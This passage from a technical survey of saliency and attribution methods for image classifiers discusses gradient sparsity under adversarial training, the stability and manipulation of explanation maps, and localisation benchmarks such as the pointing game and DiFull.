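Adversarially trained networks also tend to have *sparse* gradients, in which a few inputs have large derivatives and most have derivatives close to zero. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model suggests a reason. For a two-class linear model with labels $y = \pm 1$, the worst attack lowers the margin $y(w^\top x + b)$ by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. Adversarial training therefore minimises the average of

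$$\log\Big(1 + \exp\big(\varepsilon \textstyle\sum_i |w_i| - y(w^\top x + b)\big)\Big)$$

which penalises the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty matters less once the model classifies an image correctly by a wide margin, because the loss is then nearly flat.

Penalties on a sum of absolute values favour sparse solutions. Suppose two typical images differ by 1 in feature $a$ and by 0.5 in feature $b$, and the model's scores for them must differ by 1. The weights (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.4) both achieve this. Their sums of absolute values are 1 and 1.2, so this penalty favours (1, 0), which ignores $b$. A penalty on Euclidean length would favour (0.8, 0.4), which uses both features, because the lengths are 1 and 0.89.

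Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extended this idea to non-linear networks. If an attacker can change each input by a small amount $\varepsilon$, a network's output $f$ can change by about $\varepsilon \sum_i |\partial f/\partial x_i|$, just as in the linear case. They prove that, in a certain limit, training against such attacks selects a classifier that has the lowest possible loss and, among those, minimises

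$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_i \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|\right] + \alpha\,[f]$$

The first term is the sum of absolute derivatives, averaged over the data. The second is a constant $\alpha$ times a measure of how large a network's weights must be to represent $f$. If the attacks are instead limited in Euclidean length, the first term becomes the average length of the gradient, which does not favour sparse maps.

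The theorem has several restrictions:

- It covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes.
- The numbers of training images and hidden units grow without limit, while the size of the attacks shrinks to zero.
- Training includes *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, which shrinks at the same rate as the attacks.
- The training objective is a variant of adversarial training that matches the standard one only for certain loss functions, and the loss $-\log P_y$ is not among them.

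In this limit, the penalty only decides between classifiers that are equally good. Lunk and colleagues illustrate this with two-dimensional data in which the labels inside a central square are assigned by coin flip, so the data do not determine where the boundary should go. Ordinary training produced a jagged boundary there. Training against per-input attacks produced a boundary that ran mostly parallel to the axes, so the gradient depended on one input at a time. Training against attacks limited by Euclidean length produced roughly diagonal boundaries.

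The experiments on images go beyond the theorem's assumptions. Lunk and colleagues trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 against attacks of different sizes and examined existing ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. In both cases, networks trained against larger attacks had a smaller sum of absolute derivatives and more derivatives below a given threshold. On CIFAR-10, training against small attacks had this effect with almost no loss of accuracy.

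Counting the values below a threshold is not enough to establish sparsity, because dividing every derivative by ten would also push more of them below it. Lunk and colleagues therefore used Hoyer's measure as well. For a gradient $v$ with $d$ values, it is

$$\frac{\sqrt{d} - \|v\|_1/\|v\|_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1}$$

where $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values and $\|v\|_2$ is the Euclidean length. The measure is 0 if all the values have the same magnitude, 1 if only one value is nonzero, and unaffected by rescaling. It also rose with the size of the attacks. For small networks that told frogs from ships, it was 0.12 after ordinary training, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 after training with the variant in the theorem. Neither weight decay alone nor training against attacks of limited Euclidean length increased it noticeably, as the theory would predict. The derivatives were mostly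 close to zero rather than exactly zero.

This explains sparsity better than it explains clarity in general. Networks can also have much clearer gradients when trained against attacks of limited Euclidean length, as in the experiments with digit blocks below, or with Etmann and colleagues' gradient penalty. Clarity also depends on the training method. Ross and Doshi-Velez trained networks on a mixture of ordinary and one-step adversarial images, and judged the gradients only slightly easier to interpret than those of ordinary networks. Their own gradient penalty had a much larger effect.

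A sparse map can also look meaningful for the wrong class. Lunk and colleagues computed gradients for "goldfish" and "tennis ball" on a photograph of a hummingbird. The ordinary network's maps were noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks were sparse and structured. These clearer maps might correctly show how to make the photograph more like a tennis ball, but they aren't evidence that the network has detected a tennis ball in it.

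### Training for clear gradients

If robust networks have clearer gradients, training a network to have clear gradients might make it robust. In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) tested this by adding two terms to the loss. One rewards a gradient that points in the same direction as a target map, and the other penalises large gradients. The best target maps came from applying SmoothGrad to an adversarially trained network. For comparison, they also used maps from an ordinary network and maps with randomly shuffled pixels.

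The table gives the accuracy on attacked images. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, and the attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.2 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.3% | 0.01% |
| Matching maps from an ordinary network | 56.0% | 1.8% |
| Matching scrambled maps from a robust network | 54.4% | 1.9% |
| Matching maps from a robust network | 66.9% | 14.3% |
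| Adversarial training | 73.0% | 25.4% |

Noack and colleagues conclude that interpretable gradients are a crucial factor in robustness, but the comparison with scrambled maps suggests a more modest conclusion. On MNIST, a meaningless target still produced most of the improvement, presumably because the second term kept the gradients small. SmoothGrad maps from an ordinary network helped hardly more than scrambled ones on either dataset. The content of the target clearly helped when it came from a robust network, but some of that benefit may come from copying what the robust network had learned. Noack and colleagues argue that copying does not explain all of the benefit, because smoothing the robust network's maps improved the results further in most of their tests.

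### Does a clearer map say more about the network?

Many people who use raw-gradient maps assume that inputs with larger derivatives matter more to the prediction. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, test this assumption with a procedure they call DiffROAR:

1. Train a network and rank the input values of every image by the magnitude of their derivatives.
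2. Make two new versions of the dataset. One keeps only the top $k$% of the values in each image, the other keeps only the bottom $k$%, and both set the rest to zero.
3. Train a new network of the same design on each version.
4. Subtract the second network's accuracy from the first's.

A positive result means that the inputs with large derivatives contain more information about the label. Random rankings give zero on average.

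For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the result was negative whenever $k$ was below 40%, meaning that the inputs with the smallest derivatives were more useful for classification than those with the largest. For simpler networks, the result was positive on photographs of house numbers, but the rankings were no better than random on small pictures of clothing for most values of $k$. For adversarially trained networks, the rankings were consistently informative, and training against larger attacks strengthened the effect on all four datasets.

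DiffROAR measures how much a new network can learn from the selected inputs. The original network may have relied on different inputs, so the negative result does not by itself prove that its gradient map was unfaithful. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew where the relevant information was. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

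Shah and colleagues compared ordinary networks with networks they had trained adversarially, against attacks of limited Euclidean length. Both kinds reached 99.99% accuracy. Blacking out the square pattern left nearly every prediction unchanged, so the networks were not using it as evidence. The ordinary networks' gradients still highlighted both the pattern and the digit, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

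Shah and colleagues attribute this to *feature leakage*, in which the gradient for one image also highlights places where the evidence appears in other images. When they always put the digit at the top, the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

A simplified version of the dataset shows how this works. Each input has ten positions. One of the first five contains the label, which is 1 or −1, and every other position contains 0. A network can classify all of these inputs correctly by adding up the first five positions:

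$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

Its gradient is 1 at all five positions, wherever the label is. Shah and colleagues prove that, for a very wide network with one hidden layer, one classifier with the largest possible margin has a gradient of equal magnitude at every position that could contain the label and zero at the rest. Ordinary training tends towards classifiers with the largest margin, although the theorem does not show that it always finds this one. In their experiment, an ordinary network had this kind of gradient.

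The gradient correctly measures sensitivity here, because putting a 1 in an empty position would change the score. It is misleading only when used to judge how removing a feature would change the score. Gradient times input would answer that question correctly, since it is zero at every empty position.

The same example suggests why adversarial training removes the leakage. If an attacker can change each position by 0.35, the sum can fall from 1 to $1 - 5 \times 0.35 = -0.75$, which flips the decision. A robust network has to ignore small values. It could do so by applying the following function to each of the first five positions before adding them up:

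$$h(v) = \max(0,\ v - 0.4) - \max(0,\ -v - 0.4)$$

This function is flat between −0.4 and 0.4. Under the same attack, the label's position still contributes $0.65 - 0.4 = 0.25$ and the empty positions contribute nothing, so the decision does not change. The gradient is now 1 at the label's position and 0 everywhere else, which reduces the sum of absolute derivatives from 5 to 1. Lunk and colleagues' penalty favours this kind of change. Shah and colleagues' robust network, trained against attacks of this size, likewise highlighted only the label's position.

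More recently, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on three ordinary image datasets and found much smaller gains in faithfulness. The table gives the results for raw gradients, with the ordinary network first in each pair.

| | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.9% → 79.9% | 90.9% → 80.5% | 96.3% → 70.8% |
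| Sparsity (higher is sparser) | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.49 → 0.68 | 0.51 → 0.53 |
| Instability relative to output (lower is better) | 11.03 → 13.12 | 2.33 → 2.55 | 2.74 → 2.88 |
| Faithfulness (higher is better) | 0.22 → 0.21 | 0.20 → 0.23 | 0.13 → 0.13 |

The faithfulness measure is how quickly accuracy falls as the highest-scoring pixels are removed. It barely changed for raw gradients but improved for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. These results may differ from those of Shah and colleagues because this test removes pixels without retraining the network. The attacks used in training on ImageNette were also very small, and the resulting network classified only 12.2% of attacked images correctly, so one would not expect its gradients to change much.

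Adversarial training made the maps more stable when Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the images. But it made them less stable relative to the network's output, measured as the change in the map divided by the change in the class scores. This second result may partly reflect how the measure is built. Adversarial training discourages large changes in the output, and a smaller denominator raises the ratio even if the maps change as much as before.

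Bhusal and colleagues reduced the problem by blurring the values in an early layer during adversarial training. They showed raw-gradient maps from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students' trust in the classification averaged 2.02 with maps from ordinary networks, 3.08 after adversarial training and 3.14 when the training included blurring. Trust rose this much even though the maps' faithfulness score changed by at most 0.04 on these two datasets.

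A robust network's gradient map explains only that network, even when the map is more faithful. Someone trying to understand an existing classifier's decision learns little from the gradients of a replacement that may use different features and is 25 percentage points less accurate on ImageNette.

### Using attacks as explanations

An attack can also serve as an explanation, because it shows a specific change that would have led to a different decision. Ross and Doshi-Velez suggest this use for networks whose gradients people can interpret. One of the attacks they tested, the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Approach, is close to an attribution method. It repeatedly looks for a pixel, or a pair of pixels, whose change would raise the probability of a chosen class and lower the probabilities of the others, so it alters only a few influential pixels.

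Attacking an ordinary network usually produces an image that looks like the original digit with some stray dots. When the network was trained with a gradient penalty, many of the altered digits looked like the attack's target digit. Ross and Doshi-Velez showed 11 people examples from both kinds of network and asked which digit each image most plausibly showed. With attacks on handwritten digits, people chose the target for 16.4% of the images from the penalised network and 2.0% of those from an ordinary one. With house numbers and a different attack, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. Participants also considered the penalised networks' mistakes reasonable more often, but with so few participants the differences fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

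Unlike a heatmap, this kind of explanation is easy to check, since anyone can give the altered image to the network and see whether the decision changes. But if an attack turns a 3 into an 8, it shows only one change that was enough to make the network classify the image as an 8. Other changes might have worked too, and the attack does not show which parts of the original image led the network to classify it as a 3.

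## How stable the explanations are when the input barely changes

A change to the input as small as those in adversarial examples can alter the explanation without changing the decision, so two photographs that look identical and get the same label can have very different attribution maps.

### Why the explanation can change when the output does not

A ReLU network can output the larger of its two inputs, $f(a, b) = \max(a, b)$, by computing $b + \max(0,\ a - b)$. At (1.01, 1) the output is 1.01 and the gradient is (1, 0), because a tiny change to $b$ has no effect. At (1, 1.01) the output is still 1.01, but the gradient is (0, 1). Changing each input by 0.01 moves all the credit from $a$ to $b$.

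| Method | Scores at (1.01, 1) | Scores at (1, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1.01 and 0 | 0 and 1.01 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.1 | 0.53 and 0.47 | 0.47 and 0.53 |
| LIME with a large bandwidth | 0.51 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.51 |
| Shapley value | 0.51 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.51 |

Integrated Gradients is no more stable than the raw gradient here, because the straight path from the baseline stays on one side of the line $a = b$. SmoothGrad averages gradients from both sides of the line. LIME and the Shapley value use only the outputs for the masked copies, and these outputs hardly change.

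### How much gradient maps change

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested raw gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs that a small classifier, SqueezeNet, had labelled correctly. They changed each pixel value by a limited amount without changing SqueezeNet's label. They compared the explanation maps from before and after using rank correlation and the share of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels that appeared in both maps.

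Some of the changes were random, moving each input value up or down by a fixed amount. Others were made deliberately in up to 300 small steps, like the iterated attacks on decisions, but each step followed the gradient of a measure of how much the map had changed. One version lowered the scores of the pixels that had ranked highest, another moved the map's centre of mass, and a third concentrated the map in a chosen region.

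Random changes of 8 levels reduced the average overlap to below 30% for all three methods, and the deliberate changes reduced it far more. In one photograph of a trailer truck, the deliberate changes moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the truck. Integrated Gradients was the most stable of the three methods.

The overlap figure for random changes understates how stable the maps would look to a person. It counts exact pixels, so it falls even if the bright pixels only move around within the truck. Ghorbani and colleagues note that random changes did not substantially alter the overall shape of the maps.

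Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, seems to make explanations more stable in practice. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports a maximum sensitivity of 1.45 for raw gradients, 1.20 for Integrated Gradients and 0.74 for SmoothGrad, where lower is better.

### The curvature account

For a small change $\delta$ to the input, the gradient of a smooth class score changes by about

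$$\nabla S(x + \delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

where $H$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives. In a linear model $H$ is zero and the gradient map never changes. In a deep network, the direction that changes the gradient most can differ from the direction that changes the score most. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between these directions on 1,000 small images and found that they tended to be close to perpendicular. This is why someone can alter the map without altering the decision.

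In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made small changes to a photograph of a dog until its explanation map matched that of a cat photograph. They also made the map for one photograph spell out "this explanation was manipulated". They repeated this kind of test on VGG-16, using 100 images for each of six methods, including guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation. No classification changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001.

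All the images with exactly the same class score form a surface, and the gradient at each image is perpendicular to that surface. If the surface is flat, moving along it leaves the gradient's direction unchanged, but if it curves sharply, the direction can change a lot over a short distance. For example, moving 1 unit along a circle turns the perpendicular by about 0.6 degrees if the radius is 100, and by about 57 degrees if the radius is 1.

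Let $h$ be the gradient rescaled to length 1. For two images $p$ and $p_0$ on the same surface, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d_g(p, p_0) \le \beta\, C\, d_g(p, p_0)$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the greatest curvature nearby, and $d_g$ is the shortest distance along the surface, which can be much longer than the straight-line distance between the images. The constant $C$ depends on the network's weights. The theorem covers networks that use the rounded ReLU described earlier, where a smaller $\beta$ means more rounding. The bound grows without limit as $\beta$ grows. A ReLU network's surfaces are flat pieces that meet at sharp edges, like the right-angled corner at $a = b$ in the example above.

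Based on this bound, Dombrowski and colleagues propose *β-smoothing*, which replaces the ReLUs with the rounded version when computing the map, usually with $\beta$ around 1, and leaves the classifier unchanged. In the example, $\beta = 10$ gives scores of 0.525 and 0.475 at (1.01, 1), almost the same as SmoothGrad with a noise level of 0.1. The scores are similar because, as they prove for a one-layer network, β-smoothing equals the average gradient over noisy copies of the input, for noise that closely resembles a Gaussian. β-smoothing takes much less computation than SmoothGrad, though, because it needs only one forward and one backward pass.

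In the experiments, lowering $\beta$ restored the original map of a manipulated photograph. The smoothed maps were also harder to manipulate for someone who knew about the smoothing.

However, the smoothed map explains a different network, which may be unable to do the task. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) measured accuracy and sensitivity, the largest change in a map's direction that they could produce with little change to the output. Sensitivity ranges from 0, meaning no change, to about 2. Both networks in the table sort photographs from Imagenette into ten classes.

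| Network | ResNet-50: accuracy | ResNet-50: sensitivity | Vision transformer: accuracy | Vision transformer: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Rounded activations added after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Rounded activations during training | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

When Mehrpanah and colleagues rounded the activations of a trained ResNet-50, the maps became perfectly stable, but the network's accuracy was no better than chance. Dombrowski and colleagues' classifier keeps its accuracy because it still uses ReLUs for its decisions. But if the smoothed network that produces the maps is no better than chance, the maps explain the classifier poorly, so it would make sense to check the smoothed network's accuracy before trusting them.

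Training with a larger learning rate worked about as well as using rounded activations, and it avoided their loss of accuracy. Large steps tend to make training settle where the loss changes gently as the weights change. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove, under idealised assumptions, that this also lowers the curvature with respect to the input. The benefit often did not extend to maps made from a transformer's attention weights.

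### LIME and SHAP

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure instability as the largest change in an explanation $h$ per unit of change in the input, among inputs within a distance $\epsilon$:

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|h(x) - h(x')\|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

For the two inputs in the earlier example, this ratio is 100 for the raw gradient, 5.6 for SmoothGrad and 1 for LIME.

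On simple two-dimensional data, LIME's and SHAP's scores were stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably between neighbouring inputs for a two-layer neural network. In a comparison of seven methods on a network that reads handwritten digits, faint noise hardly changed the network's probabilities but changed every method's explanation, LIME's most of all. Raw gradient maps were also strikingly different for two nearly indistinguishable photographs of a bull mastiff, to which a ResNet gave probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307.

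Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola conclude that methods that query the model are more prone to instability than gradient methods, and call this unsurprising. It is surprising in one respect, because gradients can jump when a ReLU switches on or off. If the superpixels and masks are held fixed, LIME's coefficients are weighted sums of the network's outputs, so they cannot jump unless an output jumps.

LIME is unstable partly because its superpixels and masks are not fixed. Changing a few pixels can move the boundaries between superpixels, which changes the features that LIME scores. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola attribute the instability to LIME's sparse, superpixel-based explanations, in which a whole patch of pixels can gain or lose its score at once. LIME's scores also vary between runs on the same input, and *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando,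 2026) reports that they varied more than SHAP's in its tests. If this variation alone changes the scores by 0.05 and the inputs are 0.01 apart, the ratio of score change to input change is already 5. The ratio also depends on the scale of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten makes a method look ten times less stable.

Some evidence suggests that querying the model does not in itself make explanations unstable. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares eleven methods on eight image networks, including convolutional networks and transformers, and finds RISE significantly more stable than LIME. Both methods mask the image at random, but RISE averages the masks instead of fitting a linear model to superpixels.

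Stability is only one concern with these methods. Sarpong and Commey note that surrogate methods can also miss a model's real behaviour because they query it on unnatural inputs.

### A guarantee for SmoothGrad and continuous LIME

Agarwal and colleagues prove a limit on how fast some explanations can change. It applies to the explanation $h$ that SmoothGrad and C-LIME (LIME with Gaussian noise instead of masks) share when both use enough samples. If the gradient of the model is never longer than $\nabla f_{\max}$ and the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the theorem states that

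$$\|h(x) - h(x')\| \le \frac{\nabla f_{\max}}{2\sigma}\,\|x - x'\|$$

For example, if the largest gradient has length 1 and the noise level is 0.1, the explanation should change by at most 5 times the distance between the inputs.

The constant seems too small, though. In the earlier example, the gradient always has length 1, and with a noise level of 0.1, SmoothGrad changes by 5.6 times the distance between the inputs. The function $|x|$ exceeds the stated limit by more, since its SmoothGrad score changes at a rate of about $0.8/\sigma$ at $x = 0$, while the limit is $0.5/\sigma$.

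A safe version of the bound is twice as large. SmoothGrad averages the same gradients at both inputs but weights them by two different Gaussian densities, $p$ and $p'$, so the averages can differ by at most the largest gradient times $\int |p - p'|$. By Pinsker's inequality, which Agarwal and colleagues also use, this integral is at most $\|x - x'\|/\sigma$. The corrected rate is $\nabla f_{\max}/\sigma$, which still supports the main conclusion that explanations become more stable as the noise gets wider or the model's gradients get smaller.

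The rate does not depend on the number of features, but the bound is still very weak for photographs. If all 150,528 values in a photograph change by one grey level, the distance between the two images is $\sqrt{150{,}528}/255 \approx 1.5$. With a typical noise level of 0.15, the corrected bound on the change in the explanation is 10 times the largest gradient. Two averages of gradients cannot differ by more than twice the largest gradient, so the bound is uninformative. Limiting the change to a tenth of the largest gradient would require a noise level of about 15, but pixel values only run from 0 to 1.

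Even moderately wider noise makes an explanation less local. For example, at (1.3, 1), $b$ has no effect on $\max(a, b)$ unless the gap of 0.3 closes. SmoothGrad gives $b$ a score of 0.02 when the noise level is 0.1 and 0.34 when it is 0.5. The second explanation is more stable because it averages the model's behaviour over a wider area, much of which lies on the other side of the line $a = b$.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the stability of SmoothGrad and C-LIME on small networks trained on tabular data. For each input, they generated ten close neighbours and recorded the largest difference between the explanations. This difference approached zero for both methods as the number of samples increased. SmoothGrad levelled off after about 200 samples and was somewhat more stable than C-LIME. The theorem does not cover the standard version of LIME for images.

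### Is the method at fault, or the network?

Ghorbani and colleagues do not think their results show that gradient methods are broken. When a slight change to the image changes the map a lot, both maps can be right, because the network's sensitivity may have changed too.

The stability of an explanation depends on the network as well as the method. In Mehrpanah and colleagues' experiment, changing only the training reduced the sensitivity of the maps from 0.61 to 0.10. Adversarial training can also make gradient maps more stable. The network matters even for methods that don't use gradients. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, prove that models with smoother outputs allow stronger stability guarantees for SHAP and RISE. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) finds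 that Grad-CAM maps became more sensitive to small image changes as training progressed and accuracy rose, especially for VGG-16.

The answer also depends on whether the map is meant to show sensitivity or the effect of removing features. In the example, a small change moves all of the gradient from $a$ to $b$, but removing either feature alone still lowers the output by 0.01 or less, and removing both lowers it by 1.01. The jump in the gradient is therefore misleading only if the map is read as showing the effect of removal. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola similarly distinguish someone debugging a model, who may want to see its unstable reactions to background noise, from someone trying to understand what it has learned, who may need an explanation that is more stable than the model itself.

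Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, try to separate the method's instability from the network's. They argue that the network may treat two inputs differently even when they look alike to a person, so differences between their explanations should not count against the method. In one example, they made copies of an image by adding random noise. The network misclassified about half of the copies with noise of up to 0.05, and 85% of those with noise of up to 0.06.

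Their definition of similar inputs therefore includes the output. An input $\tilde x$ is similar to $x$ if its score for the predicted class, $F_y$, is close as well:

$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde x)| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \|\tilde x - x\|_2 \le \rho$$

Their metric, *Output Similarity-based Robustness* (OSR), is the average distance between the explanation of $x$ and the explanations of similar inputs, so lower is better:

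$$\text{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\big[\|h(x) - h(\tilde x)\|_2\big]$$

The similar inputs come from a small generative network, trained separately for each image on about 1,500 copies of that image. The network learns to produce variations that look like the original and get the same label.

They compared OSR with older metrics on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. For each dataset they trained one network well and stopped training another after one or two passes through the data, which gave accuracies of 84% and 57% on CIFAR-10, for example. The older sensitivity metric, which compares explanations of nearby training images with the same predicted class, ranked the methods differently for the two networks:

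- On digits, SmoothGrad came second to raw gradients for the well-trained network and first for the other.
- On CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients moved from last place to fourth.
- On X-rays, guided backpropagation dropped from third place to last.

OSR ranked the methods in the same order for both networks on every dataset. Kiourti and colleagues take this as evidence that OSR measures the explanation method rather than how well the network was trained.

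The new definition of similarity is sensible, but the consistent ranking is weaker evidence than it seems. The formula for OSR does not rescale the maps, so a method that produces small scores will tend to look stable on any network. The comparison also covers only two networks per dataset and leaves out LIME and SHAP. Because $\delta$ was 5, the inputs are not always very similar. For the photograph with scores of 5 for Pomeranian, 4 for tennis ball and 0 for teapot, the definition would still count a nearby image with scores of 10, 4 and 0 as similar, although the probability of "Pomeranian" rises from 73% to 99.7%. For raw gradients, no choice of inputs can fully separate the method from the network, because the map consists of the network's derivatives.

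A stable explanation can still be wrong. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that minimising sensitivity alone leads to an explanation that is the same for every input. In Kiourti and colleagues' tests, SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity, which they measured by removing sets of pixels and checking whether the explanation's scores predicted the change in the output. When *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested LIME, SHAP and a third method on simple models whose correct explanations are known, LIME was the least stable but the most accurate.

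## Testing whether the highlighted region is in the right place

A stable map may still highlight the wrong place. Localisation tests check for this by comparing the map with a region treated as correct. In some tests, that region is the object in the photograph, as outlined by a person. In others, researchers alter the image or the network so that they know which pixels caused the decision.

### Annotated objects

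The *pointing game* checks whether the highest-scoring pixel of a map lies on the object. A method's score is the share of images where it does. This ignores the rest of the map, so researchers also use broader measures. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) reports *relevance rank accuracy*. If the object covers 5,000 pixels, this is the share of the map's 5,000 highest-scoring pixels that lie on the object. *Playing the network backward* also measures how much of the total score falls on the object. It uses exact outlines, because a bounding box gives a map credit for any background inside the box.

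The size of the object determines what counts as a good score, because the share of a random map's score that falls on the object is about equal to the share of the image the object covers. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) uses datasets in which the outlined area averages 29.7% of the image for photographs of pets and 1.4% for X-rays of collapsed lungs. A rank accuracy of 0.3 would be excellent for the X-rays but no better than chance for the pet photographs.

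The table shows results from *Playing the network backward* for a vision transformer on 565 ImageNet photographs. LRP-γ is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that gives extra weight to positive contributions.

| Method | Pointing game | Top pixels on the object | Share of score on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.361 | 0.386 | 0.411 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.706 | 0.675 | 0.517 |
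| LRP-γ | 0.873 | 0.816 | 0.644 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.961 | 0.823 | 0.565 |

KernelSHAP's lead in the pointing game comes largely from how the test handles ties. KernelSHAP gives every pixel in a superpixel the same score, so all the pixels in its top superpixel tie for highest, and the test counted a hit if any of them fell on the object. When the researchers instead picked one of the tied pixels at random, KernelSHAP lost its lead to LRP-γ.

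A method can also do well on these tests without explaining the decision. Kavak and Wachinger found that guided backpropagation scored 0.837 in the pointing game on ResNet-50. They also compared each map with the map for a randomly chosen wrong class, on a scale where 1 means that the two are identical, and the similarity was 0.98. In a photograph with one main object, a method that outlines the object will do well whichever class it is supposed to explain. Good localisation does not have to come at this price, though. Integrated Gradients, averaged over 16 baselines of random noise, scored 0.851 in the pointing game with a similarity of only 0.40. (The second pair of figures also covers a transformer, so the comparison is approximate.)

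These tests can also penalise a faithful map. LIME's map of Ribeiro and colleagues' husky photograph, which highlights the snow, would fail any of them. Cedro and Chlebus trained or fine-tuned 11 networks and compared maps from five methods with expert annotations. Some networks predicted well even though their maps placed almost none of their positive scores inside the annotated area. The localisation score cannot show whether those networks relied on something outside that area or the maps were wrong.

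Cedro and Chlebus also found that larger networks did not localise better in most comparisons, and that pretraining usually improved accuracy but did not consistently improve localisation. Scores on annotated objects therefore depend on both the network and the explanation method, so it is risky to compare methods across studies that used different networks.

Choosing a method's settings to maximise localisation can make its explanations worse. One of the new methods in *Playing the network backward* has a setting that controls how narrowly the map concentrates. Sharpening the map raised the share of the score on the object from 0.461 to 0.723 but did not steadily improve results on a faithfulness test. The paper acknowledges that sharper maps can leave out evidence outside the object that the network uses.

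### Grids of images

In a grid test, researchers tile several photographs of different classes into one image and explain the network's score for one class. The entire photograph of that class counts as the correct region, so if the network recognises a boat partly by the water around it, highlighting the water is still correct.

Let $A^+(p)$ be the score of pixel $p$ if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. The localisation score for tile $x_i$ is the share of all positive scores that fall inside it:

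$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_j \sum_{p \in x_j} A^+(p)}$$

In a 2 × 2 grid, a perfect map scores 1 and a map with evenly spread scores gets 0.25.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele point out in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) that the other tiles can still affect the network's score. If two tiles show different breeds of dog, the fur in one may raise the score for the breed in the other, so a map that highlights both dogs could be right. They used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

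To solve this problem, *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) introduced a test called *DiFull*, which disconnects the tiles. The network's convolutional layers process each tile separately, and each tile gets its own copy of the final classification layers. The other three tiles cannot affect a tile's score, so any credit they receive for it is an error. The test also puts photographs of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right tiles to catch methods that highlight everything resembling the class, whether or not the network used it. Such methods will highlight both tiles.

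Rao and colleagues produced 2,000 maps per method for each test on VGG19 and ResNet-152. The two tests ranked the methods quite differently:

- **Pixel-level gradient methods**, including raw gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, did poorly on the ordinary grid. Positive scores were almost as likely to fall outside the correct tile as inside it. On the disconnected grid they were nearly perfect, because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is exactly zero.
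- **Grad-CAM** did well on the ordinary grid and worse on the disconnected one, where it highlighted both photographs of the repeated class. Because it averages the derivatives over all positions, it cannot tell which of two active areas the score came from.
- **Occlusion**, which slides a patch over the image, did well on the disconnected grid, since covering a disconnected tile changes nothing. **RISE**, which averages random masks, did poorly on both. A pixel in the wrong tile gets credit whenever a mask happens to leave it visible together with the right tile.

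Rao and colleagues did not test LIME or KernelSHAP. LIME also uses random masks, but its regression separates each superpixel's effect from the effects of others visible at the same time. With enough masked copies, its coefficients for disconnected tiles should be close to zero.

Doing well on the disconnected grid is easy, and even guided backpropagation does it. The test only penalizes credit given to pixels that could not have affected the output, so a method can highlight anything within the connected tile and still do well.

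Grad-CAM has an advantage on the ordinary grid partly because it explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer. When Rao and colleagues also applied Integrated Gradients and gradient times input to that layer, both localised about as well as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM did poorly when they applied it to early layers.

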